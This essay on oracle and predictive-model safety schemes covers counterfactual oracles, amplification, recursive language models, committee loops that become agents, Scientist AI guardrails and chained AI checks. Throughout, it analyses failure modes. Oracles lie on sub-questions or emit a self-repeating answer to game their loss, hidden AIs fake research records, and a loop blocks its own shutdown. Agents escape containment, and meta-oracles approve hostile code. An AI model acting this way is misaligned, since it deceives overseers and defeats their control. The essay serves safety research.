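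*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) worked out the plan in much more detail. One of its examples, asking a model what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050, closely resembles Dai's entry. The models of the time probably could not take such a question literally. The researchers showed an early GPT-3.5 model excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. They took this as weak evidence that the model treated text about the future as fiction. If so, it would answer the 2050 question by predicting what somebody writing today might put under that date.

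One remedy they suggest is to label all the training text with its true date and source. Another is to train the model on texts in date order, so that it always has to predict something later than anything it has seen. This would mostly give it practice at predicting a short time ahead, but they think people could probably reach much further by repeating a reliable short prediction many times.

The wording of a prompt also affects the quality of the work a model predicts. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a later GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying that no single solution existed. When they presented the same title as that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model generated an introduction announcing a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at solving the problem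 or just what such a report might contain.

Feeding the output back in causes a problem that Dai's loop does not have. Suppose people ask a model for a year of research, paste the result into a new prompt with tomorrow's date, and ask for another year. The model must then predict a world in which a year of research appeared overnight. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this is less likely than the same research taking a year, and each repetition makes the history less likely still. Meanwhile, the probability that a powerful AI already existed and faked the whole record stays roughly constant.

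This can go wrong quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model initially assigns the hidden AI a probability of 1 in 10,000. It also assigns a 1 in 100 chance that people without such an AI would produce each overnight year of research, while the AI would certainly produce it. The probability of the hidden AI is then about 1% after one overnight year, 50% after two, and 99% after three. At that point, the model's next answer will most likely be a prediction of what that AI would write.

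People could try to make human authorship more plausible by adding reports of events that would hold back AI development. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, or even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. But an AI that already exists could fake those reports too. The model might also correctly conclude that a model like itself wrote the research. Hubinger and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the model may not expect that other model to be trustworthy.

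Dai's oracle avoids this trap if it has the history of the series, because it doesn't have to guess where the earlier answers came from. A language model is given only a text and has to infer what kind of world would contain it. Developers could imitate erasure by scoring the model only on text that people had already written, so that its predictions could never affect their own accuracy. But *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* warns that this might weaken the model's predictions of futures in which people use it, and every round after the first is such a future. A comment on a related post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, says that if people forbid the model to simulate itself, they still have to place future research in the past without making a malicious AI the most likely explanation for it.

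Hubinger and colleagues also consider a scheme closer to the counterfactual oracle. People commit to ignoring the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and then ask the model to predict a world in which that number came up. This is more plausible than a world where people ignore a powerful predictor for no reason. But the model might still predict that an AI had tampered with the generator, and other predictors in that world could still influence events. The researchers are generally pessimistic about the approach.

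They preferred to split a problem among many separate predictions, each covering a short period, and never to paste one answer into the prompt for another. This prevents the compounding in the alloy example, where the search can't begin until the model of cracking exists. It may also increase the risk of meeting a deceptive AI. If each prediction has an independent probability p of imitating one, people should expect to meet one after about 1/p predictions, or 1,000 if p is 0.1%. The risk doesn't grow with the number of predictions if the model's information already establishes whether such AIs exist, because then either all the predictions imitate one or none do.

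Even if all of this works, people can safely ask only for work that humans could have done. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in perhaps five years. Anything better would look like the work of an AI. They compare this to an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 must have come from exceptional human players but by 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. To avoid asking for too much, they suggest trying less and less likely prompts, measuring the quality of the results, and stopping when it no longer improves.

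They hoped that the first models capable of transforming the world would fall below this limit, and that people could use them to help align later, more powerful models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published two years later, also calls for an AI that is not an agent, but proposes it as a foundation for safe superintelligence.

Hubinger and colleagues expected other researchers to use predictive models to make AI more capable. Anyone with a similar model could ask it for next year's capabilities research as easily as for next year's safety research. They concluded that by the time a model could predict a full solution to AI safety, there would be very little time left to use it.

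## Questions answered by asking further questions

In Dai's loop, people finish one round before they begin the next. Nested queries let people split a problem too large for any one person into parts, split those parts again, and pass the answers back up.

### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to train an AI on problems that people can neither solve nor judge unaided. In this method, called amplification, a person splits each question into parts for several copies of the AI to answer. Training on the combined answers produces a better AI for the next stage.

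Here is a small example, based on one of their test problems. Five pupils change seats every Monday. The pupil in seat 1 moves to seat 3, the one in 3 to 5, the one in 5 to 2, the one in 2 to 4, and the one in 4 to 1. Where will the pupil who starts in seat 1 be after eight moves? Someone who is willing to combine only two steps at a time can split the question like this:

- Eight moves from seat 1? Seat 2.
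  - Four moves from seat 1? Seat 4.
    - Two moves from seat 1? Seat 5.
    - Two moves from seat 5? Seat 4.
  - Four moves from seat 4? Seat 2.
    - Two moves from seat 4? Seat 3.
    - Two moves from seat 3? Seat 2.

This tree has three levels and seven questions. Its branching factor is two, because each question above the bottom level leads to two others. For 64 moves, the tree would have six levels and 63 questions.

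Amplification avoids building the whole tree. At first the AI answers at random, but the person can answer two-move questions from the seating list, and the AI learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer a four-move question by asking the AI two two-move questions, and the AI learns to copy those answers as well. After six stages the AI can answer 64-move questions directly, although the person has never combined more than two steps.

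The method is meant for questions whose answers can't be looked up. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transport system. An AI trained to imitate a planner's judgement would inherit the planner's mistakes, and an AI trained on real outcomes would have to wait about ten years for new data. With amplification, a planner can ask copies of the AI about costs, likely use and possible risks, and then weigh the answers. Splitting the question this way doesn't have to be efficient, because the AI can still learn from ten copies working together even if they do only 10% better than one.

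Christiano described an ideal form of this process in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an everyday example in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. Someone deciding where to go on holiday asks one copy to look up flights, another to compare climates and a third to check the travel rules.

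A reader of Christiano's post, Richard_Kennaway, asked how the process ever ends, since no one does any work if every Hugh passes his question on unchanged. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split only the ones that are too complicated. For example, a Hugh who cannot prove a conjecture could ask three copies to prove three lemmas that would settle it, and each copy could ask for further lemmas. Kennaway thought this would only produce the answer Hugh would have reached alone, but faster.

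These schemes can take an enormous amount of work, though. cousin_it asked what people could solve if each had one day and could ask the next level ten questions, with ten levels in total. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could contain pointers to other material, but said most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Such guesses are hard to test. Barnes noted that a tree of 30 questions takes 30 different people, because none of them can be allowed to know the wider context. Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, needs far fewer people because it follows a single path down the tree.

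### Hubinger's oracle version

Hubinger's entry in *Contest* puts a counterfactual oracle, M, in the place of the trained AI. People ask a question, Q, and the oracle's answer is M(Q). If an erasure happens, the scoring works like this:

1. A person answers Q without seeing M(Q), and may ask the oracle anything except Q. Each of these sub-questions has its own chance of an erasure, which people handle in the same way. The person's final answer is H(Q | M).
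2. An automated system, such as a language model, compares the two answers and gives the oracle the loss

L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

where d measures how far apart two texts are. The oracle does best by making this loss as small as possible, so it predicts what a person would answer with the oracle's own help. Christiano had already defined this variant of HCH for prediction algorithms. He observed that it cannot be more capable than the algorithm behind it, and suspected that it would be less capable.

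Scoring takes few people because the oracle answers most of the sub-questions. If people ask b sub-questions at a time and each is erased with probability p, one erasure requires 1/(1 − bp) people on average, provided bp is below 1. With ten sub-questions and a probability of 1%, that is 1.11 people.

But the oracle's score on Q depends on a standard set by a person who now reads the oracle's answers to sub-questions. Armstrong had described oracles that nobody questions further until the episode ends, and Dai asked whether breaking this rule was safe. The oracle might choose its answer to a sub-question to make the answer to the main question easier to predict.

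Suppose the main question is whether a town should build a bridge or a tunnel, and the person asks the oracle which is cheaper, when in fact they cost the same. If the oracle says so, the person is equally likely to choose either, and the oracle can predict the choice only half the time. If the oracle falsely says that the bridge is much cheaper, the person always chooses the bridge, and the oracle predicts this every time. The lie affects the oracle's score on the sub-question only if an erasure happens there too, which is 1% of the time. Otherwise, the person reads the answer and it isn't scored.

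Christiano replied that an oracle with an episodic objective has no reason to lie, because lying would not improve its score on the sub-question. Hubinger was less sure, and suggested rewarding the oracle only when every sub-question also has an erasure. No false answer could then influence a person whose work counts towards the score. But the oracle would almost never earn a reward, since the chance of ten erasures in a row at 1% each is one in 10²⁰. Hubinger accepted that this would work only if developers could give the oracle its objective directly, without many training examples. He thought any counterfactual oracle depended on the same strong assumption, because a system that learned its goals in training would probably care about more than the erased cases.

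For an oracle that does need training, he proposed two approximations. People could raise the probability of erasure with each further sub-question, or make the reward grow exponentially with the depth at which an erasure happens. Either way, most of the expected reward would come from cases where people had answered the whole tree themselves.

Dai objected that such a tree is exponentially large. People would run out of resources long before they finished it, so the oracle would have no useful result to predict. Cousin_it's tree needs more than a billion people, compared with seven for the questions about the pupils. Dai preferred to ask what a few people would write after thinking normally for a while, as in his entry about forum posts, and did not see what the tree added. He also argued that if complete erasure was a bad target, approximating it made little sense. Hubinger called this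 "a good point".

He then tried to remove the benefit of lying in another way. Let n be the number of questions in the tree that have erasures, with n at least 2, and let d_Q be the distance between the person's answer to Q and the oracle's. The new loss subtracts the average distance for the other erased questions:

L(Q) = d_Q − (1/(n − 1)) × (the sum of d over the other n − 1 questions)

These losses always add up to zero. If three questions have distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the losses are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. If the copies of the oracle then make people easier to predict, so that every distance falls by 0.2, the losses stay the same. The copies therefore gain nothing by working together.

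Hubinger himself pointed out that the subtracted average doesn't depend on the oracle's answer to Q, so subtracting it doesn't alter the changes that gradient descent makes. The formula helps only if developers can make the oracle pursue that particular loss. Using a separate oracle for each sub-question doesn't solve this problem either. Hubinger observed that an oracle that optimizes for the others' scores and one that optimizes only for its own could look almost identical in training.

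### An answer that tells people to repeat it

Another comment on the entry described a way for the oracle to get a perfect score without predicting anything. The oracle answers every question with the same text, a convincing argument that the reader should give this text as their own answer. The person scoring Q asks a sub-question, reads the text, and repeats it. Their answer matches the hidden answer word for word, so the loss is zero. The trick fails only at the bottom of the tree, where people answer without consulting the oracle.

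cousin_it had raised the same possibility about HCH, calling it a "universal answer". In reply, Christiano conceded that if the chain of questions need not end, his definition allows more than one solution. He thought people would have to do some work to rule out a bad one, and would not rely on a method to find the good one by itself.

Hubinger's rule against asking Q again doesn't rule out circles, because someone answering Q might ask R, and someone answering R might ask Q. Honest answers to both give a loss of zero, but so does the self-repeating text, so the formula doesn't favour either. Requiring every sub-question to be simpler than the question it came from prevents circles. People then answer the simplest questions unaided. An oracle that minimises its loss on each question separately has to get those right, so it works from honest answers one level up, and so on to the top.

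However, scoring rarely reaches the simplest questions. If each question has ten sub-questions and the erasure probability is 1%, an erasure at the top leads on average to a tenth of a scored question on the second level and a hundredth on the third. Scoring reaches the tenth level about once in a billion times. An oracle that adds up its scores could get those questions wrong with almost no effect on its total, and use the self-repeating text everywhere else. People can reduce this risk by also asking simple questions directly. Christiano and colleagues set a similar requirement for amplification, but their reason is that the AI's help will be useless unless it practises on every kind of sub-question that might come up.

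### Is nesting riskier than a sequence?

Dai suspected that an oracle trying to do well on a fixed set of questions would gain from manipulating people when the queries are nested in a tree, but not when they are asked in sequence. He assumed that each question in a sequence comes with a full record of the earlier ones. The oracle might then influence which question people ask next, but it could not make that question easier, because the record would already include its influence. In a tree, a sub-answer changes what people say about the main question, as in the bridge example.

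Christiano doubted this distinction because influence in a sequence can reach the next answer as well as the next question. Dai admitted that his assumption would fail if the first oracle escaped and gave the second oracle a false record.

They also discussed what Dai called "simulation warfare", in which one AI influences another through the simulations it might run. For example, an oracle that suspects it is inside another's simulation might give the answer that the simulator will reward. Dai thought that oracles higher in a tree could use this against lower ones, whereas an oracle in a sequence that cared only about its current question would have no reason to. Christiano replied that an oracle that had not yet seen its question could pressure earlier oracles to get it an easy question. Dai agreed, but thought that showing each oracle its question first would solve the problem for sequences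 but not for trees.

Christiano considered the whole line of argument "a doomed game". Even if manipulation would raise a score, training may not produce a system that manipulates. He wanted to know which system training would select, and suggested assuming that developers pick whichever one best predicts the answers people gave after past erasures. In that case, a new candidate cannot make those people more predictable, because they have already answered. This weakens the case against nesting, but only for systems trained this way. Dai pointed out that Christiano's argument also undermined the contest, which had asked entrants to reason about incentives. The two did not agree on whether nesting made a difference.

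### Running one person's day again and again

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual intervals, or QACI, use a simulated person instead of a trained AI to answer the questions. At a known moment, a real person receives a gigabyte of random data and later produces a gigabyte in reply. An idealised reasoner uses the data as a marker to find that moment in its model of the world, then works out what the person would have replied if given a question instead.

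One interval may be too short for a hard problem, so the person can use the reply to request another. They write down their progress, and the reasoner runs the same interval again with those notes in the file. Each run starts with the same person at the same moment, and they know about earlier runs only from the notes. Nobody fixes the number of runs in advance, and the person can also request several runs at once or a different procedure.

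The last reply is a formula that rates possible policies for an AI. The reasoner is unsure what the world is like, so it averages the ratings:

u(π) = the sum over all α of μ(α) × u_α(π)

where π is a policy, μ(α) is the probability of a hypothesis α about the world, and u_α is the formula that the person would write if α were true. The AI then acts on the policy with the highest average.

Leake liked that the loop itself contains no AI. Someone could have explained it before the industrial revolution by imagining magic that sends messages back in time. The simulated person can also take as many runs as the problem needs, whereas in the real world somebody else might build a dangerous AI first.

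A critic objected that averaging lets bad hypotheses influence the result. Suppose the reasoner gives a 5% probability to hypotheses under which the reply comes from something hostile. If the honest formulas use ratings from 0 to 1 and the hostile ones give a harmful policy 1,000, that policy averages at least 50 and is chosen. The critic suggested picking one hypothesis at random and following its formula, which would be safe 95% of the time but would leave a 5% chance of disaster on a single draw. Limiting all ratings to the same range would also reduce the hostile influence, though it would not remove it.

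The critic also objected on logical grounds that a person could ask for the opposite of whatever QACI returns, and no yes-or-no answer would be consistent with that request. The language for writing formulas therefore cannot describe the whole procedure, even though the person is supposed to be able to call the procedure again. The critic asked, too, why the person should have to write a formula for rating every policy when the reasoner could ask for the best action in each situation. Above all, QACI needs a reasoner that weighs every hypothesis about the world, which no real computer can do.

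### Amplification on five toy problems

Amplification is much easier to try. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested it on five artificial problems. One was a larger version of the seating puzzle, with up to 64 seats and 63 moves. The other four tasks were to work out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions, add up the values that match a pattern, find the label on a group of connected points, and find the distance between two points in a network.

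A short program split the questions in place of a person. To avoid running it millions of times, the researchers trained a second model to imitate it, which took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the problem. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification learned in almost as few training steps, but used about twice as much computation per question. The researchers had not hoped to do better, since amplification is meant for problems where nobody has the correct answers to train on.

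The network problem shows that circular questions can be harmless. To find the first step on the route from x to y, the program asked the AI that same question. It got a second candidate by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, checked that both candidates were neighbours of x, and kept the one with the shorter reported distance. Hubinger's rule would forbid this method, but it worked because the program could look up the true connections at every stage, so the AI could not keep confirming its own wrong answers.

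The researchers acknowledged that their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems, because every problem they chose came with a known way of splitting it.

### Language models that call themselves

Language models can now do the splitting as well. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies this to texts too long for a model to read at once. The method stores the text in a programming environment and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, sends the pieces to other models in a loop, and stores and combines their answers. Unlike amplification, this method needs no training, but the model has to build a new tree for every question.

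Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 four kinds of task. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of computer code. BrowseComp-Plus requires facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and draw a conclusion from the totals, and OOLONG-Pairs to compare nearly every pair of entries. At depth 0, the model can write code but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths those models can make calls of their own. GPT-5 ran the top level, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The scores are out of 100:

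| Set-up | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Most of the improvement on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus comes from storing the text outside the model, not from nested calls. OpenCode, a coding agent that could read the documents from a file, scored 94 on BrowseComp-Plus. Nested calls matter more when the answer depends on almost everything in the text. They raised the OOLONG score by 20 points. Scores on OOLONG-Pairs kept improving with each level of nesting, while the average cost rose only from $0.33 at depth 1 to $0.39 at depth 3, but those scores come from only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 66 to 56 on CodeQA when it could make nested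 calls.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other open models and got worse results from deeper nesting. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 42.1 at depth 1 and 33.7 at depth 2. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 without recursion, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. On a simple search for a phrase hidden in a long text, DeepSeek's score fell from 100 to 85 and then to 70 as recursion deepened, while its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Wang ran each test once on 20 questions, so the drop from 85 to 70 is a difference of three answers. DeepSeek's score of zero on OOLONG without recursion is misleading, because the model had found answers but put them in the wrong format.

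The individual mistakes are more informative. One question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in a text. At depth 2, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with those numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. A copy that received the question without the text could easily make this mistake. In another case, DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes writing a step-by-step count and never gave its answer in the required form. These are failures of communication between copies, not attempts to manipulate anyone, and they provide little evidence about Dai's worry because nobody was rewarding the models for predicting what a person would conclude from their answers.

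Training can make models better at splitting up problems. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a larger model doing this, and the small model's scores rose by a median of 28%. They focused on teaching it to write the code and make the calls, since answering a sub-question is much like answering any other question.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that call copies of themselves without a separate programming environment. The model writes a marker followed by a sub-question, and a new copy starts with only that sub-question, so it has no information about the larger problem beyond what the sub-question includes. The copy can make further calls in the same way. When it finishes, its answer, but not its reasoning, goes back into the text that the calling model is writing. This closely resembles Hugh and his machine,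 with a language model in Hugh's place.

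## When a loop of questions becomes an agent

In most of these schemes, a person reads the final answer and decides what to do. In Dai's committee entry in *Contest*, which he called "Superintelligent Agents", a machine instead carries out each predicted recommendation immediately and then asks the oracle for the next one. The committee may recommend asking the oracle something else before acting, so a system that only predicts advice can start to plan.

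### One pass through the committee loop

Suppose a committee manages a town's reservoir during a drought, and a program can give orders to the waterworks, hire contractors and pay bills. One pass might go like this:

1. The program asks what the committee would recommend doing next. The oracle predicts that it would compare three actions: banning garden watering, drilling a well, and buying water from a neighbouring town.
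2. The program asks what would happen if the town took each action. The oracle predicts the score out of 100 that the committee would give the results after six months: 55 for the ban, 70 for the well and 40 for buying water.
3. The program asks what the committee would recommend if it knew these three predictions. The oracle predicts that it would choose the well.
4. The program hires a drilling firm, adds the outcome to its records, and returns to the first step.

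If an erasure happens at step 1 or 3, the real committee meets, reads the relevant earlier answers and decides. But if it happens at step 2, the town has to take the action in question so that somebody can score the prediction. That could mean buying water, the worst of the three options. The committee therefore can't safely list an action just to find out how bad it would be.

The pass contains five questions. If each has a 1% chance of an erasure, 95% of passes have no erasures, and no committee member does anything in those passes.

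The oracle does best by predicting the committee's words and scores accurately, whatever they are, so none of its answers is a choice of its own. The choice happens at step 3, which compares three predicted futures by the committee's standard and selects one action. The loop optimises because it makes this comparison on every pass and takes the winning action.

Optimisation can do harm even when the oracle is honest. Suppose all three actions have a true score of 50, and the oracle's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the three predictions will then be about 58 on average. With 1,000 such actions it would be about 82, and the loop would carry out an action that is no better than the rest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the phrase "false treasures" for plans that look good only because the model of the world is wrong.

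In a simpler entry, "Consequentialist", Dai let a low-bandwidth oracle choose an action from a list, with a reward that depends on how well things turn out. cousin_it warned that if a hostile AI is about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle may recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could then give the oracle the maximum reward. The committee loop gives the oracle no such reason to influence events, since nobody acts on an answer that counts towards its reward.

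### Picking from what people would propose

Dai wrote that asking about many candidate actions in this way would in effect produce "a kind of quantilizer". The AI researcher Jessica Taylor came up with the idea of a quantilizer. It ranks the actions that people might plausibly take by expected value, then picks one at random from the top fraction q (the best tenth if q = 1/10). A maximiser would instead take the highest-scoring action, however strange.

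The random pick limits the damage from a bad ranking. A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was among people's own proposals. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from following a randomly chosen proposal.

The committee loop has a similar limit if the oracle draws each candidate independently from what the committee might propose. Let γ(a) be the probability that the committee would propose action a, and let n be the number of candidates. Action a can win only if it is among the n draws, so

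P(a wins) ≤ n × γ(a)

This is the quantilizer's bound with q = 1/n. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 would poison the water supply, and that the oracle mistakenly gives every such proposal the top score. The loop then picks one of them at most 0.3% of the time with three candidates, but about 63% of the time with 1,000.

The loop is only "a kind of" quantilizer because the committee takes the best candidate, while a quantilizer picks one at random from the top. The committee may also list its candidates deliberately, as in the drought example. If it does, the limit no longer applies in this form.

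Repetition weakens the protection quickly. If each pass can make an action n times as likely, k passes can make a sequence of actions nᵏ times as likely as it would be if the committee always followed its first idea. With three candidates and ten passes, that is a factor of 59,049. The loop could therefore produce a harmful ten-step plan even if the committee would be extremely unlikely to think of it.

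### The dispute over tools

Long before the contest, people argued about whether an AI built as a tool would remain one. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute, for neglecting AI that works like Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could likewise work out which action would best serve some aim, explain the plan and its alternatives, and leave the decision to its users.

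Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps works because its designers already know what drivers want from a route. An AI that made plans for the wider world would have to search an enormous number of plans, each with countless effects, and decide which effects to mention. Its users couldn't discover the omitted effects by reading the plan, so the AI would still need to know what those users cared about.

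Someone who agrees with Karnofsky could answer that anyone with a powerful predictor can use it just to make predictions, since turning it into an agent takes extra work. Dai's entry suggests that the extra work may be small, requiring a few standard questions, a record of the answers and a program that follows instructions.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would have strong economic reasons to do that work. A tool needs a person at every step, so a business that uses one will lose to a competitor whose AI acts by itself. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. The essay repeats a warning from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people can misuse even an oracle that stays safely confined.

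Commercial development has largely gone the way Branwen expected. Most of today's AI agents are language models that a program calls repeatedly on their own outputs. The program gives the model a task, the model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the updated text and writes the next command. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that this can work even with a model that has only learned to continue human writing. The prompt states a goal, and the model produces what a person with that goal would probably write.

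Developers usually also train their models with rewards for good results, so the model inside the loop may have acquired goals of its own. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. These incidents are weak evidence about Dai's loop, because the models' training, rather than the repeated calls, may have caused them.

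### A predictor that is meant to stay a predictor

Bengio wants to build an AI without such goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI". One part of it generates theories to explain what people have observed, and another averages over those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal organisation, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to develop an alternative to current AI.

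The proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. Bengio and his co-authors think an AI needs all three to escape human control, so they try to remove goal-directedness and limit affordances to giving probabilities. But the loop in the drought example still has all three. The oracle supplies only the intelligence, while the program supplies the affordances and the committee's scores supply the preferences.

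The 2025 proposal acknowledges this problem. Somebody could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, carry out the answers, and feed the results back in. They might even do so by accident. The Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer, but a user can include earlier answers and results in the next question.

Bengio and his co-authors also want to use the Scientist AI in a loop. It would propose experiments, people would run or simulate them, and the results would help it choose between theories. The only aim of this loop is to reduce uncertainty, which is much narrower than the aim of the town's loop. Bengio and his co-authors still worry that the system might propose tampering with the source of the data to gain more information. They suggest leaving such tampering out of the world it models and having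 a second Scientist AI screen the experiments for danger.

In later work from LawZero, Bengio and colleagues distinguish more sharply between the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and the Scaffold, the code that queries it and determines what to do with the answers. They say the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. Their safety theorem covers only the Predictor, and they leave the safety of agents built around it to future work. Meanwhile, they require every choice in the Scaffold to follow explicit rules that people can audit.

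One of those rules is a guardrail. Before the Scaffold releases an answer or takes an action, the Predictor estimates how much doing so would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with holding back. If the increase reaches a threshold, the Scaffold holds back. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty before the patch runs.

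Limiting the risk added by each step doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose the guardrail allows any step that raises the logarithm of the odds of harm by less than 0.05, or the odds by about 5%. If these effects add up, 100 permitted steps can multiply the odds by almost 148, raising a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that the total stays acceptable. For a series of known length, they suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the steps.

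Holding back may also stop being safe once the system is an agent. An oracle that declines to answer usually leaves things as they were, but a program that stops halfway through drilling may leave an open shaft or a contaminated water supply. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent needs a cautious fallback action instead. Heitzig would also let the guardrail use a range of probabilities rather than a single estimate. The guardrail could then allow the action, block it or defer the decision, depending partly on the top of the range.

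*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection. The Scientist AI has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so the untrusted agent seems unnecessary. One answer is to build the agent from the Scientist AI itself, which the 2025 proposal suggests as a starting point for stronger guarantees. That would avoid putting an untrusted model in charge of planning, but it would bring back the committee loop's problem, in which a component that was safe because it wasn't an agent is used to build one.

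### Which protections survive

A person who approves every action still provides the protection that Karnofsky had in mind, as long as they can tell a good action from a bad one. But reviewing 500 steps at two minutes each takes almost 17 hours. Dai connected the oracle directly to the machinery so that the agent could act faster. He noted that cousin_it's message from next week might simply recommend an action, so it could do much the same job with a person between the oracle and the action.

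Some automatic limits also remain. The program can reject any command that isn't on a fixed list, and it can stop after a set number of passes. If the questions and answers are in ordinary language, people can read the record and see which goal the loop was pursuing, which is much harder when the goal is hidden inside a trained model.

The counterfactual reward still gives the oracle no reason to manipulate anyone, but an honest prediction can now cause harm directly. Suppose the town plans to switch the program off while the well is half finished. The oracle correctly predicts that the committee would have wanted the program to keep running, so the program blocks the shutdown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that self-preservation and similar goals can return in this way when people ask an AI for plans of action, even if its training never rewarded those goals.

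The oracle's lack of memory offers little protection once the program that queries it keeps a record for it. An episodic objective doesn't limit the loop to a single episode either, because the program can spend two years carrying out one plan.

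## Using one oracle to vet another

Every scheme so far depends on facts about the oracle that its users can't easily check, such as whether it cares only about the current episode. If the oracle is much more capable than its users, they may not be able to check at all. A somewhat weaker system that they already trust might be able to check for them. Once the oracle has passed, they can use it to help test a still stronger one.

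### A chain that starts with people

Armstrong proposed this in *Chaining God* (2008), eleven years before he ran the contest. People begin with an AI simple enough for them to understand. That AI checks a slightly more capable one, which checks another, and so on up to an AI far beyond human understanding. People never have to judge the top AI unaided, because a line of checks connects it to a system they understand. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong wrote that this reduces the hard problem of making AI friendly to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

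The top AI would then work out the consequences of various moral systems, and people would decide whether they could accept them. Armstrong thought people are very bad at predicting such consequences but good at judging them. He called the procedure imperfect, and also political because the outcome would depend on who made the decisions and how.

Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining* summarises what people should do when the chain fails. If any AI in the chain reports a problem with itself or another, they collect diagnostic information and start again from the bottom. They also start again if the chain passes its checks but behaves badly. If it refuses to let them shut it down, they can only negotiate. The worst case is a break that nobody notices, because every later check then relies on an untrustworthy AI.

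Keeping the chain safe also takes time, because each AI has to stay within the understanding of the one below it and every restart goes back to an AI that people can follow. The AIs in the chain may eventually report that these checks are preventing further progress. People would then have to stop or accept an AI that nothing they trust has checked.

### Classifying oracles and attacking them

One entry in *Contest* proposed a meta-oracle, which reads the code of another oracle and outputs 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. People would test it like this:

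1. They send a 1 or a 0 to a generator oracle, which writes the code of a safe oracle or a malevolent one. They then erase its memory.
2. Generators of several kinds fill a large database this way. Nobody reads or runs the code.
3. The meta-oracle classifies every oracle in the database.
4. If its verdicts don't match the original requests, at least one of the systems is mistaken or hostile, and people discard them all.

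The entrant hoped for 99.999% confidence in the next verdict. A perfect record on about 300,000 random entries would be good evidence of an error rate below 1 in 100,000, but only for oracles like those in the database. A meta-oracle could pass every test and still approve a hostile oracle whose code contained a rare signal. The generators and the meta-oracle might also apply the same wrong standard of oracle safety.

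Even an accurate meta-oracle can mislead people if safe oracles are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are safe, and the meta-oracle classifies safe and unsafe candidates each with 99% accuracy. It approves 99 of the safe candidates and 99 of the 9,900 unsafe ones, so half the oracles it approves are unsafe.

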